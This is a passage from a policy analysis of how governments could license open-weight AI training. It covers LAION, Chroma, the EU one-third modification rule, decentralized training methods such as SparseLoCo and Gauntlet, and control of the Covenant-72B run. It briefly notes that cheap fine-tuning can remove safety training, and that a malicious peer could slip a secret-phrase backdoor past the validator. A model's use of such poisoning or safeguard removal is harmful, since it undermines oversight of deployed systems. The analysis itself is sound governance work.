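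The registration date later became an issue in a lawsuit that the photographer Robert Kneschke filed in April 2023 over images LAION had processed. He doubted that the association had existed before February 2022, in which case it could hardly claim the copyright exception for scientific research for datasets made in 2021. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed his claim on December 10, 2025, and accepted that LAION was a non-commercial research association, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Kneschke at least had an association to sue, rather than a scattered group of programmers. LAION's *Privacy Policy* also names the association as the body responsible for personal data and gives a street address in Hamburg, details that a licensing authority would need too.

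Money is the most likely reason for large projects to acquire a legal form without being told to. They need one to employ staff, receive most grants and sign a contract for thousands of chips. Members of an informal group may also be personally liable for what it does, though there is little evidence that this worry drove either EleutherAI or LAION to form a legal entity. The grassroots projects that Linåker and colleagues describe all had a nonprofit or a company behind them. But the researchers mostly chose projects with the most downloaded models and left out hobby-level work, and they acknowledge that less visible or failed projects may be missing. Such a sample would be more likely to miss groups that never registered.

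A project with no legal entity of its own can also use a fiscal sponsor, a registered nonprofit that receives and accounts for money on the project's behalf. Metagov sponsors Public AI, a project that supports publicly built models such as those of the Swiss AI Initiative. EleutherAI offers the same service to other research communities, according to its *Building the Global Research Community*. Whether a sponsor would make a suitable licensee depends on the sponsorship agreement. Under some agreements, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor, whose board can then stop it. Under others, the sponsor only passes on grants and would be no better a licensee than the foundation that paid for Marin's chips.

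### A large model without an organization

Chroma, a text-to-image model released in 2025, had no visible organization behind it. Its maker uses the pseudonym lodestonerock. The release announcement, reposted as Diffus' *Chroma* (2025), reports about 105,000 hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips and lists a tipping site and two cryptocurrency addresses for donations. The model's page, *Chroma1-Base*, thanks an anonymous donor for funding the pretraining run and data collection.

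An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 105,000 hours at full speed would come to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Training runs commonly achieve 30% to 40% of peak speed, which gives

0.3 to 0.4 × 3.7 × 10^23 ≈ 1.1 to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is probably just above the lower European threshold and at least twice the computation behind GPT-NeoX-20B. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour per chip, the run would have cost between $210,000 and $315,000. One rich donor can pay that without a grant agreement or payroll. However, the maker started from an existing model. The page for Chroma's high-resolution version, *Chroma1-HD*, lists its base as FLUX.1-schnell, an open model from the German company Black Forest Labs.

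On the five tests for a licensee, Chroma's maker is the opposite of a university consortium. One person apparently controlled the run and could have stopped it at any time. But the authority would not know whom to write to, could not count on the maker still being around in five years, and could threaten little beyond the loss of a pseudonym's reputation. It might trace the maker through payments or whoever rented out the chips, but that would require an investigation.

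Small, informal teams can still be publicly identified. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a language model trained only on English text published before 1931. The model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, using about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The announcement lists Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford but no organization, though talkie's account on the hosting site Hugging Face is labeled "non-profit". The grantmaker Coefficient Giving and the company Anthropic helped with funding and computing. An authority could contact all three people, and they have careers to protect. In April they said they were already training a larger model, at the level of GPT-3.

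Chroma shows that a project can exceed 10^23 FLOP without registering, but projects above 10^25 FLOP might still usually register. At the same prices and 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million to $21 million. An anonymous gift of that size seems less likely, and a cloud company would want a creditworthy customer for a contract that large. There is therefore some reason to expect that a high threshold would mostly cover projects with a legal entity somewhere. This reasoning weakens as computing gets cheaper, and it doesn't apply if contributors lend the project their machines.

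### Revoking a license after release

If a licensee breaks its license conditions after publishing a model's weights, the authority can revoke the license and stop the licensee's future training, but it cannot recall copies of the weights. People have downloaded EleutherAI's models more than 100 million times. A developer at Meta told Linåker and colleagues that users had fine-tuned and re-uploaded about 60,000 versions of Llama, the company's family of open models.

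Open models come with copyright licenses, which are separate from any license a government might require of developers. Chroma is released under Apache 2.0, a standard license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and that is irrevocable for users who follow its conditions. Revoking the maker's developer license would not withdraw these permissions. A legislature could ban possession of the model, but it would then have to enforce the ban against everyone who has a copy.

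As with Marin's checkpoints, other people can continue training from the published weights. A former contributor could do so under a new project name, and would need a license only if the new work crossed the threshold on its own. Modest further training can change a model substantially. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which people cheaply removed a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. The paper adds that the developer of an open model has less oversight of such changes than a company that keeps its weights private.

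Revocation would still have some effect. Linåker and colleagues summarize earlier studies which found that users on Hugging Face crowd around a new model and soon move on to the next. A group that cannot publish anything new would probably lose most of its ordinary users within a year or two. But someone who wants an old model for one dangerous ability, the user who worries the authority most, has no reason to move on. Revocation might also stop the people who know the model best from publishing a corrected version, so the authority should let them do so.

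Most licensing requirements for open-weight models therefore have to apply before publication. The authority could license training and publication separately and require tests in between. One test could check whether the model's safeguards survive further training intended to remove them. EleutherAI is developing safeguards meant to withstand such training. Volunteer projects are also easier to inspect than companies at this stage. EleutherAI plans its research in public channels, so an inspector could follow a project from its first week without asking for documents.

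### The one-third rule and a chain of modifiers

As with Tapestry's partners, someone who modifies a published model usually becomes a provider under European law only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The European Commission's guidelines limit the new provider's duties to documenting the changes and the new training data.

Marin 32B took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so a modifier could use up to 4 × 10^23 FLOP without becoming a provider. For a dense model with 32 billion parameters, that is enough to train on about 2.1 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning on 5 billion tokens, a fairly generous amount, would use less than 0.1% of the original compute. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model.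 Chroma's maker used more than three times that amount and would probably be a provider if the release counted as commercial.

The rule applies to each modification separately. If a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and ten people modify it in turn, each adding 30% of the original model's training compute, the total depends heavily on whether "original model" means the first one in the chain or the one each modifier received.

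| After modifier | Total if each adds 30% of the first model | Total if each adds 30% of the model received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 9 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| 10 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 1.38 × 10^25 |

If the one-third share is measured against the model each modifier received, the ninth modifier takes total compute past the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. The developer of the first model is the provider of a much smaller model, so there may be nobody who has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model, but designation puts duties on a provider, so it would first have to decide which of the ten is the provider.

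Small volunteer groups can make little use of the gap. In the faster-growing chain, the ninth modifier uses about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as Marin's whole 2026 run, and anyone who can afford that much computation is not hard to find. If each modifier adds only 30% of the first model's computation, each step uses about twice as much computation as Chroma did, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would take thirty steps. Deliberate evasion is the more serious possibility, because a single funder could divide one large run among ten nominally separate modifiers.

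When volunteers train a model in separate steps, a regulator should ask whether the steps followed a common plan. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes a tiny project in which volunteers take turns on one run. Each claims the run, downloads the current model, trains it for a while, uploads the result and releases the claim. However small each turn is, all of them belong to one run, and whoever set up the project is its coordinator, whereas strangers who happen to build on one another's work have none.

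A treaty could close the gap by counting all the computation used to train a model and the models it was built from. That rule alone would require a student who fine-tuned a very large model on a laptop to get a license, so the treaty would also need to exempt modifiers who added less than a minimum share of the total, perhaps 1%. Modifiers would have to know the history of the model they started from, and developers would have to publish it.

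No rule based on shares of computation would catch every dangerous modification. Williams and colleagues report research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. One modifier who uses such methods well could therefore add more risk than ten who only train the model for longer. Williams and colleagues expect that regulation will mostly have to target the original developer, with direct rules for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

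### Whether a software steward could hold the license

The European Union already has a legal role for organizations that support volunteer software. The Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU, puts its main duties on manufacturers and lighter ones on "open-source software stewards". A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes giving sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and which ensures that those products remain viable. Stewards are typically foundations. An individual cannot be a steward, so Chroma's maker would not qualify, and neither would a chat group without legal personality. People who only contribute code to a product they are not responsible for have no duties under the Act.

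A steward must write down and follow a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with the authorities and give them the policy on request. It must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that it helps develop the product, and serious incidents that affect the systems it provides for development. Authorities can order it to correct failings but cannot fine it. Manufacturers have had to report since September 11, 2026, but the article on stewards' duties applies from December 11, 2027.

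The Act is a model to borrow from, but it probably does not govern weights directly, because it defines software as computer code and a file of trained parameters may not count as code. As a licensee, a steward would be identifiable and long-lasting and would have a reputation to lose, but it may lack control over the project. The Linux Foundation's AI and data branch is the steward of RWKV, an open language model that began with a small community around one EleutherAI member. Such hosting can give a project a neutral home without giving the host any say over a training run. The launch announcement of the AI Alliance similarly describes its nonprofit's role in Project Tapestry as a "community home" that hosts and supports the work.

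In other projects the steward and the maintainers are the same people. SpeakLeash's founders decide what to train, and EleutherAI's core staff have the last word on its main software. Such organizations could hold a license because they control the training, not because they are stewards. An authority could test for this control by checking who signs the contract for the computers and who can publish from the project's account. If it is the foundation in both cases, the foundation can stop a training run and hold back a release.

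The Cyber Resilience Act's lighter duties for open-source stewards would be hard to transfer to open-weight models in any case. Stewards can have lighter duties because a manufacturer that builds open-source code into a commercial product is responsible for the security of the whole product. A dangerous open-weight model may reach its users without going through a manufacturer. Software stewards can also help distribute a fix, but nobody can make people who hold a model's old weights replace them.

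A treaty could instead require every steward of a large model to take control of its training and accept full responsibility. Some foundations would agree, especially those that already pay the maintainers. Others would probably drop the project rather than answer for people they do not employ, and the maintainers could then continue with no legal body behind them.

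## How a model is trained on computers scattered across the internet

Almost all the projects described so far trained on machines that one donor, agency or company had set aside for them, so an authority could at least have located the machines. Other projects borrow computers from many owners and connect them over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organization trains a model at several distant sites. In decentralized training, independent contributors provide the computers and no central body coordinates them.

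OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. The largest training runs draw more than 100 megawatts, and a company may find that much electricity more easily in several places than in one. Using several sites makes little difference to licensing, because OpenAI is still the developer.

Kryś and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, a 2024 language model trained on computers on several continents, as an example of decentralized training. But a company, Prime Intellect, organized the run and approved the contributors, so it doesn't meet their definition. They acknowledge that no training system was fully decentralized when they wrote, though some developers aim for it. A run can still be centrally controlled if a single server combines everyone's work, or if an organization assigns tasks to the machines and monitors them. In practice, people call a run decentralized because many parties own the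 computers, even though someone may still be in charge of it.

Each contributor's computer, or group of computers, is called a peer. Only approved contributors may join a whitelisted run such as INTELLECT-1, while anyone with suitable hardware may join a permissionless run.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Developers usually spread training over many chips by data parallelism, which uses several identical copies of the model. At each step, every copy processes different text and works out how each of its parameters should change. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, known as gradients, and all apply the average, so they stay identical. A gradient contains one number for every parameter, typically 32 bits (4 bytes) long. For a model with 72 billion parameters, that comes to 288 GB at every step. The cables inside a data center can carry this in seconds.

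Home and office connections are far too slow to send a full gradient after every training step. The best evidence on how to get around this comes from Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter language model that the company Covenant AI announced in March 2026. The paper *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each participant can upload at most 110 megabits a second. At that speed, sending one full gradient would take 5.8 hours, while a training step took about 40 seconds. Over the run's roughly 186,000 steps, the uploads alone would have taken more than 120 years. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) gives a similar calculation for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Training it this way at 60 megabits a second, a typical consumer upload speed, would take 5,000 years.

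### DiLoCo: exchanging updates less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). Copies of a model train separately and then merge their changes, much as Project Tapestry's partners would. Each copy takes many steps between merges, up to 500 in the original experiments, and then sends the others only the difference between its new parameters and the shared starting point. This difference is no larger than the gradient from a single step, so copies that merge every 500 steps communicate 500 times less than copies that share gradients at every step. According to Epoch AI, this caused only a small loss of quality.

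The loss occurs because each copy drifts toward the text it sees, and the loss grows with the number of copies. Going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training computation. Epoch AI estimates that if this pattern continued, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times as much computation as a centralized run to produce an equally good model. A decentralized project would therefore cross a fixed compute threshold with a weaker model than a company's, so a licensing rule based on computation would be somewhat stricter for the decentralized project.

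The peers training Covenant-72B had to make each update smaller, because DiLoCo alone would have left their chips idle about half the time. At 40 seconds a step, 500 steps take about 5.6 hours, and uploading the full difference would have taken another 5.8. Exchanging updates more often than every 500 steps, to limit the drift, would have left the chips idle for even more of the time.

### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

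Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a 2025 method that adds heavy compression to DiLoCo. Every round begins with all peers holding the same parameters, θ. Each peer r trains alone for H steps, which gives it slightly different parameters, θᵣ. In Covenant-72B, H was 30. The peer then computes the difference from the shared model:

Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

Next, it adds whatever it did not send in earlier rounds, stored as eᵣ, after shrinking that remainder by a factor β (0.95 in this run). It divides the result into blocks, keeps the k largest entries in each block, whether positive or negative, and rounds them. The update it sends is

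Sᵣ = Q(Top-k(βeᵣ + Δᵣ))

where Top-k stands for the selection and Q for the rounding. The peer stores the rest for the next round:

new eᵣ = βeᵣ + Δᵣ − Sᵣ

Finally, every peer downloads the updates from all R contributing peers, averages them and applies the average to the shared model:

new θ = θ − α × (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_R) / R

The number α controls how far the shared model moves. With α = 1 and no compression, the new shared model would be the average of the peers' models. The team kept α at 1 for most of the run. Late in training, when progress slowed, they lowered it to 0.65, which helped.

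The stored remainder keeps small but persistent changes from getting lost. Suppose a block has only four values, a peer may send one of them, and the peer's difference in the first round is (0.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3). The peer sends the 0.9 and stores the rest, reduced by 5%, as (0, 0.19, −0.095, 0.285). If the next difference is (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.1), adding the stored values gives (0.3, 0.39, −0.095, 0.385), and the peer sends the 0.39. The second value was not the largest in either round's difference, but it was positive in both, so it added up.

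In the real run, each block had 4,096 values, and a peer sent 64 of them. After rounding, a value takes 2 bits. The other peers also need to know its position in the block, which takes 12 bits because 2^12 is 4,096. One block therefore needs

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

compared with 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits without compression, or about 146 times as many. Most of what the peers send is positions. In theory, a position could take as little as 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that getting near that limit slowed the system down too much.

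A full update for the 72-billion-parameter model shrinks from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Peers send an update only every 30 steps, so each uploads about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary data parallelism.

Lidin and colleagues report that each round had 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the link speeds they give. Uploading 2 GB at 110 megabits a second takes about 145 seconds, and downloading updates from 19 other peers at their stated limit of 500 megabits a second would take another ten minutes. Either many peers had much faster connections, or some data was transferred while the chips were computing. Even at the stated speeds, the chips would have been busy more than 60% of the time, so the method would still be practical. But if the links were several gigabits a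 second, the peers were probably in data centers.

Each peer uploaded its update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the others downloaded it from there, so the peers did not connect to one another directly.

### How Gauntlet chooses which updates to use

If anyone can join, some contributors will send useless or harmful updates. A paid contributor can save money by submitting random numbers or copying somebody else's work, and a saboteur may want to damage the model. The Covenant-72B project screened updates with Gauntlet, a scoring system that runs on Bittensor. This blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers, pays contributors in its own currency, TAO. A validator, meaning the scoring software and whoever operates it, tests the updates and selects which ones to apply to the model.

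Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe the first version, which they used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The validator takes a sample of text, D, and measures the model's loss on it, which is a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. It then applies one peer's update on a small scale and measures again:

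LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − bΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, Δ is the peer's update and b sets how much of it the validator applies. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the peer scores 0.002. A negative score means the update made the model worse.

These scores vary too much from round to round for the validator to compare them directly, and there isn't time to test every peer in each round (the 2025 run tested five). The validator therefore uses the scores only to rank the peers tested in the same round, then uses that ranking to update their long-term ratings. The rating system, OpenSkill, works somewhat like chess ratings, but for contests with more than two players.

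To detect copying, the validator assigns each peer its own portion of the training data and checks whether the peer's update improves the model more on that portion than on other text. An honest peer usually passes, but a peer that copied another's update passes only about half the time, because that update came from different data. The validator keeps a running average in which each pass counts as +1 and each failure as −1, so a copier's average stays close to zero. It multiplies this average by the rating to get the peer's overall score, so a copier cannot earn much even if its updates improve the model.

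The validator also runs checks that need less computation on many more peers. It checks whether an update arrived on time and in the right format, and compares a few of the peer's parameters with its own to detect whether the peer's model is outdated. In the 2025 version, each failure cut the peer's running average score by a quarter, so a peer that failed four checks in a row lost about two-thirds of its score.

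The highest-scoring peers contribute to the shared model, 15 of them in the 2025 run and up to 20 in Covenant-72B. Payment rises with the square of the gap between a peer's score and the lowest score in the group, so a peer with twice the gap earns four times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that somebody with ten chips would combine them into one strong peer instead of registering ten weak ones. The rule may also help regulators, because a run with a few large contributors is easier to trace than one with thousands of small ones.

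Gauntlet tests whether an update makes the model better at predicting text, which is a narrow test of whether the update is safe. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behavior may go undetected, and that one extreme update could do damage before the sender's score falls. Covenant-72B's system rescaled updates using their median size so that no single peer could dominate the average. Rescaling would not stop an update that predicts ordinary text well but also trains the model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase.

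### Results of the three large runs

The table compares the largest decentralized models for which Lidin and colleagues published test results with two models of similar size trained in data centers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The computation figures use the usual estimate, 6ND.

| Model | Who could contribute | Parameters | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | MMLU |
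|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved peers | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Approved peers | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with suitable hardware | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

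INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, with 100 steps between exchanges and differences rounded to 8 bits. Up to 14 peers took part at once, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips. They computed for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took more than 8 minutes. Covenant-72B was seven times as large, but its exchanges took less than a sixth as long. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on MMLU than the 41.7% achieved by Meta's Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that trained on twice as many tokens.

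Nous Research, an American AI company, trained Consilience on its Psyche network. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* explains that a program on the Solana blockchain tracks the state of a run, while the peers send gradients directly to one another. The Consilience run used DeMo, a compression method in which peers exchange updates at every step but prioritize the largest changes. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than random guessing on MMLU, but it scored 76% on a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing gives 50%.

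Decentralized training may not have caused that result. Nous Research later trained two versions of another model, Hermes 4.3, one over Psyche and one conventionally, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This comparison is fairer than the table's, where the models also differ in size, data and training recipe.

Covenant-72B outscored both data-center models on MMLU but trailed them on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 80.6% against 82.9% for K2 and 84.3% for Llama 2 70B. Its MMLU score was only 62.5%, below both, before a short final phase of training on 14 billion tokens of higher-quality data, including instructions, mathematics and code. The choice of data can therefore explain some of its lead, but the comparison still supports the main claim that strangers' computers on the internet can train a model about as well as a data center with a similar amount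 of computation.

However, Llama 2 dates from 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025, before Covenant-72B was finished, that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth of the computation that went into the largest models.

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the lower European threshold. That was about a twentieth of the computation at which European law presumes systemic risk, and less than a two-hundredth of the California threshold. It was somewhat more than BLOOM used and about a fifth of what Marin's 2026 run used. A treaty that required a license for training above 10^25 FLOP would have covered none of the runs in the table.

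Reinforcement learning, which often follows the main training, is easier to spread over slow connections. The model attempts many problems, and another program scores its answers. Machines that only generate attempts need a recent copy of the model, but they send back text instead of gradients. Prime Intellect used more than 800 peers this way to train INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, an existing open model. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B, though they could not tell whether decentralization was the cause. Because California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, a regulator there would need to know about contributors who only generated attempts.

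### How many peers trained Covenant-72B

Published accounts disagree about the number of contributors. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) refers both to "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections" and to more than 70 miners, Bittensor's name for contributors. Clark gives about 20 peers. The technical paper shows where most of these numbers come from:

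- At most 20 peers could contribute to the shared model in any one round.
- On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and the validator used 16.9 of them.
- At least 70 different peer identities contributed at some point during the run.

About 17 peers trained the model at a time, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call 70 a lower bound on the number of participants because a Bittensor identity can pass from one owner to another. But their earlier paper warned that one owner can also register several identities, so there may have been fewer than 70 people or companies. An authority could not work out the true number from the blockchain alone.

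The peers were almost certainly in data centers rather than homes. The project expected each peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centers, and some had more. A server with eight of them can draw over ten kilowatts, more than most homes could supply to one machine. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rental price of such a server at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. Training took 6,190 rounds of about 21 minutes each, or 91 days. A peer renting one server at that price for the whole run would have spent about $109,000. The rent for all the peers whose updates were used would have been around $1.8 million, or around $2.7 million including the unused submissions. The run was permissionless, meaning nobody had to approve contributors, but taking part required a lot of money or access to a data center.

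About 30% of the updates that peers submitted never changed the model, which also makes it unclear how much computation should count toward a regulatory threshold. Including the computation behind those updates would raise the total from 4.8 × 10^23 to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission already counts computation spent on synthetic data that the developer later discards, so it might count rejected updates too. The difference did not matter for Covenant-72B, but it could unexpectedly push a larger project over a threshold.

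### Splitting the model between peers

In the runs above, each peer needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training, splits the model so that no peer holds all of it. *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, by Snewin, explains that the model's layers form a chain of stages, and each peer holds one stage. The peer processes the data it receives and passes the results, called activations, to a peer at the next stage. Corrections travel back along the chain in the same way. Activations are so large that, for one passage of text in a model with 7.5 billion parameters, sending them from one layer to the next at 100 megabits a second would take about 5 seconds, or almost three minutes for all 32 layers. Pluralis therefore restricts the model's parameters so that a peer can describe the activations with about a hundredth as many numbers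 and the next peer can reconstruct them without loss. This cuts each transfer to about 0.05 seconds. Several peers hold copies of each stage and average their updates, so training can continue when one of them leaves.

This method does let people contribute with consumer hardware. More than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics processors took part in Pluralis's first public run, in September 2025. Connections between them often failed, and in some rounds a peer averaged its results with only a tenth of its partners. According to Pluralis's *What is Agora?*, the model trained on 36.6 billion tokens, or about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the computation used to train Covenant-72B. An 8-billion-parameter model followed in May 2026 and trained on 532 billion tokens, or about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A 13-billion-parameter test in September 2026 used only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. All three runs stayed below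 the lower European threshold.

Pluralis itself operated 92% of the computing capacity in the 8-billion-parameter run, according to the run's public dashboard, and outside contributors operated 8%. The chips ran at about 20% of their peak speed, compared with about 40% for a similar model in a data center. Snewin describes the system as permissionless, but it includes an "authorizer" that admits each machine to the run. If a much larger run were set up the same way, Pluralis would be an obvious candidate for a license.

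CrowdGPT, a small project, also trains on home computers.

### Attempts at larger runs since March 2026

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralized training run completed by December 2026, among those whose total computation is known. Some later projects have had more parameters, but parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a run uses. Macrocosmos, another company that builds on Bittensor, started training a 100-billion-parameter model called Orion-100B in 2026. Like Pluralis, it divided the model into stages. Cruz calls Orion-100B the largest run of its kind over the open internet, but the company stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seven-hundredth of Covenant-72B's total.

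Orion-100B also did not depend on independent contributors. Macrocosmos obtained 48 Nvidia A100 chips from several providers, in five US data centers, and plans to admit outsiders later. Kryś and colleagues' term for this is distributed training. The run demonstrated that the method works at that size, and a licensing authority would have had one company to deal with.

In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz reported that Teutonic, the group that took over Covenant AI's place on Bittensor, would train a trillion-parameter model in the second half of May. The model it completed that summer, Teutonic-I, had only 8.6 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that the model scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points more than Covenant-72B.

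Teutonic-I came from a contest, not from averaging contributors' updates. Each contributor downloaded the current best model, trained it further and submitted the result. Software then compared the two versions on the same passages of text. If the new version predicted them better by a clear enough margin, it replaced the current best model. From June 2 to August 10, the challenger won 203 of 2,163 comparisons. The contest produced a chain of modifiers like the one that European law has trouble with, but these modifiers followed an organizer's rules.

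Contributors chose their own data, hardware and training time, so the organizer had no direct way of knowing how much computation went into the model. The winning versions would have had to train on about 9 trillion tokens in total to match the computation used for Covenant-72B. Around 200 H100 chips running nonstop for the 70 days could have done that, so Teutonic-I may have been the larger run. A license with a compute threshold would require the organizer to collect computation figures from every contributor, including the losers if their computation counted, and to verify them.

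Teutonic's next model is larger still. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a mixture of experts with about 110 billion parameters, of which around 7.3 billion are active for each token. In the version available in August 2026, the parameters were random numbers because training had not begun. With so few active parameters, the model would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens to match the computation used to train Covenant-72B, and on about 230 trillion to reach 10^25 FLOP.

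## Who controls a training run that anyone can join

In a permissionless training run, nobody approves the contributors, but somebody may still control the run by choosing the model, supplying the data and deciding which contributions count. Covenant-72B is the best permissionless run for checking this because its organizers published a good deal about how they ran it. They call the peers "trustless", meaning that software checked the peers' work so that nobody had to take it on trust. The word describes how contributors got in, and a regulator can learn little from it about who was in charge.

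### The division of roles in Covenant-72B

Most of the technical paper's authors worked at Covenant AI, and two belonged to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Accounts differ on who created the scoring system, Gauntlet. Clark describes it as Covenant AI's software. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of the Bittensor network, says he wrote the original mechanism, according to *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), an article on TAO Daily, a site that covers the network. He also co-wrote the paper that introduced Gauntlet. Who created it matters little for licensing, because people who publish open code cannot switch off the copies that others run.

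Covenant AI chose the model design, which it based on Meta's Llama 3, and the training data, most of which came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. It converted the text into tokens and put them in online storage, where peers fetched their assigned portions. Covenant AI could therefore have changed what the model learned, or withheld the data. Peers had a financial reason to use the data they were assigned, because Gauntlet gave them lower scores if their updates did not fit it.

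The strongest evidence of central control is that the team changed the training while it was under way. Lidin and colleagues report that participation was lower than planned about 80,000 steps in, so the team held the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, constant for 13,500 steps instead of lowering it on schedule. This lengthened the run so it could still reach its target number of tokens. When the team later lowered α, the setting for how far the shared model moved each round, every peer had to follow, because one that kept the old setting would have drifted from the shared model, failed the validator's synchronization check and lost pay.

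Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, describes smaller interventions. When peers found ways to process text faster, the team shortened the time they had in each round. The team also revised the rewards because some peers were submitting work late or falling out of sync.

A participant who deposits tokens as a stake can run a validator on Bittensor and assign contributors' rewards. The validator with the largest stake, or the most trusted one, also kept the reference copy of Covenant-72B that late or stray peers downloaded. Covenant AI does not name the operator of this main validator, but its team made repairs when the validator ran out of memory, so it probably ran it itself. Peers could join without approval, but their work counted in a given round only if the validator selected it. The operator could therefore have paused the run by selecting no updates,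 or shut out a particular peer.

Three people, known as the triumvirate, approve upgrades to Bittensor through a shared account that requires several signatures. They could have changed Bittensor's payment rules but did not help design the model.

Cloudflare could have stopped the peers from exchanging updates by closing their storage accounts, at least until the team adapted the software to another storage company. The peers supplied the computers, and each could withdraw only its own.

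Covenant AI did the final fine-tuning outside the network and published the model on Hugging Face under its own name. But it could not have kept the model secret, because every peer needed all 72 billion parameters to train, and any of them could have published a copy. Covenant AI also released intermediate checkpoints.

| Candidate | Part in the run | Identity | Control | Power to stop | Something to lose | Duration |
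|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Designed, adjusted and published the model | Yes, but its legal form is unclear | Yes | Mostly | Its reputation, and tokens it could sell | Uncertain |
| Operator of the main validator | Selected updates, kept the reference copy | Only if it is Covenant AI or comes forward | In part | For a time | Its stake | While it keeps the stake |
| The triumvirate | Approves network upgrades | Probably | No | Perhaps, through the payment rules | Probably tokens | Bittensor plans to replace it |
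| Peers | Supplied computers | Mostly no | No | Only their own machines | Payments | They come and go |
| Cloudflare | Stored the updates | Yes | No | For a time | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Hosts the finished model | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Covenant AI is the only candidate that passes the test of control. It doesn't fully pass the test of stopping, because peers with the open code, a copy of the model and their own validator could have carried on. But they would have needed another source of money, because few could have afforded to rent their servers for long without payment.

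Covenant AI has a named founder, Sam Dare, as well as staff and a contact address, but the progress report describes it as "a community developing three interconnected platforms" and mentions no registered company. An authority would have to ask which legal entity, if any, employed the staff and held the tokens.

### The provider under European law

Covenant-72B generates text and exceeded the lower European threshold, so someone should have a provider's duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the provider is either the coordinator or the whole consortium, depending on the facts and the contracts.

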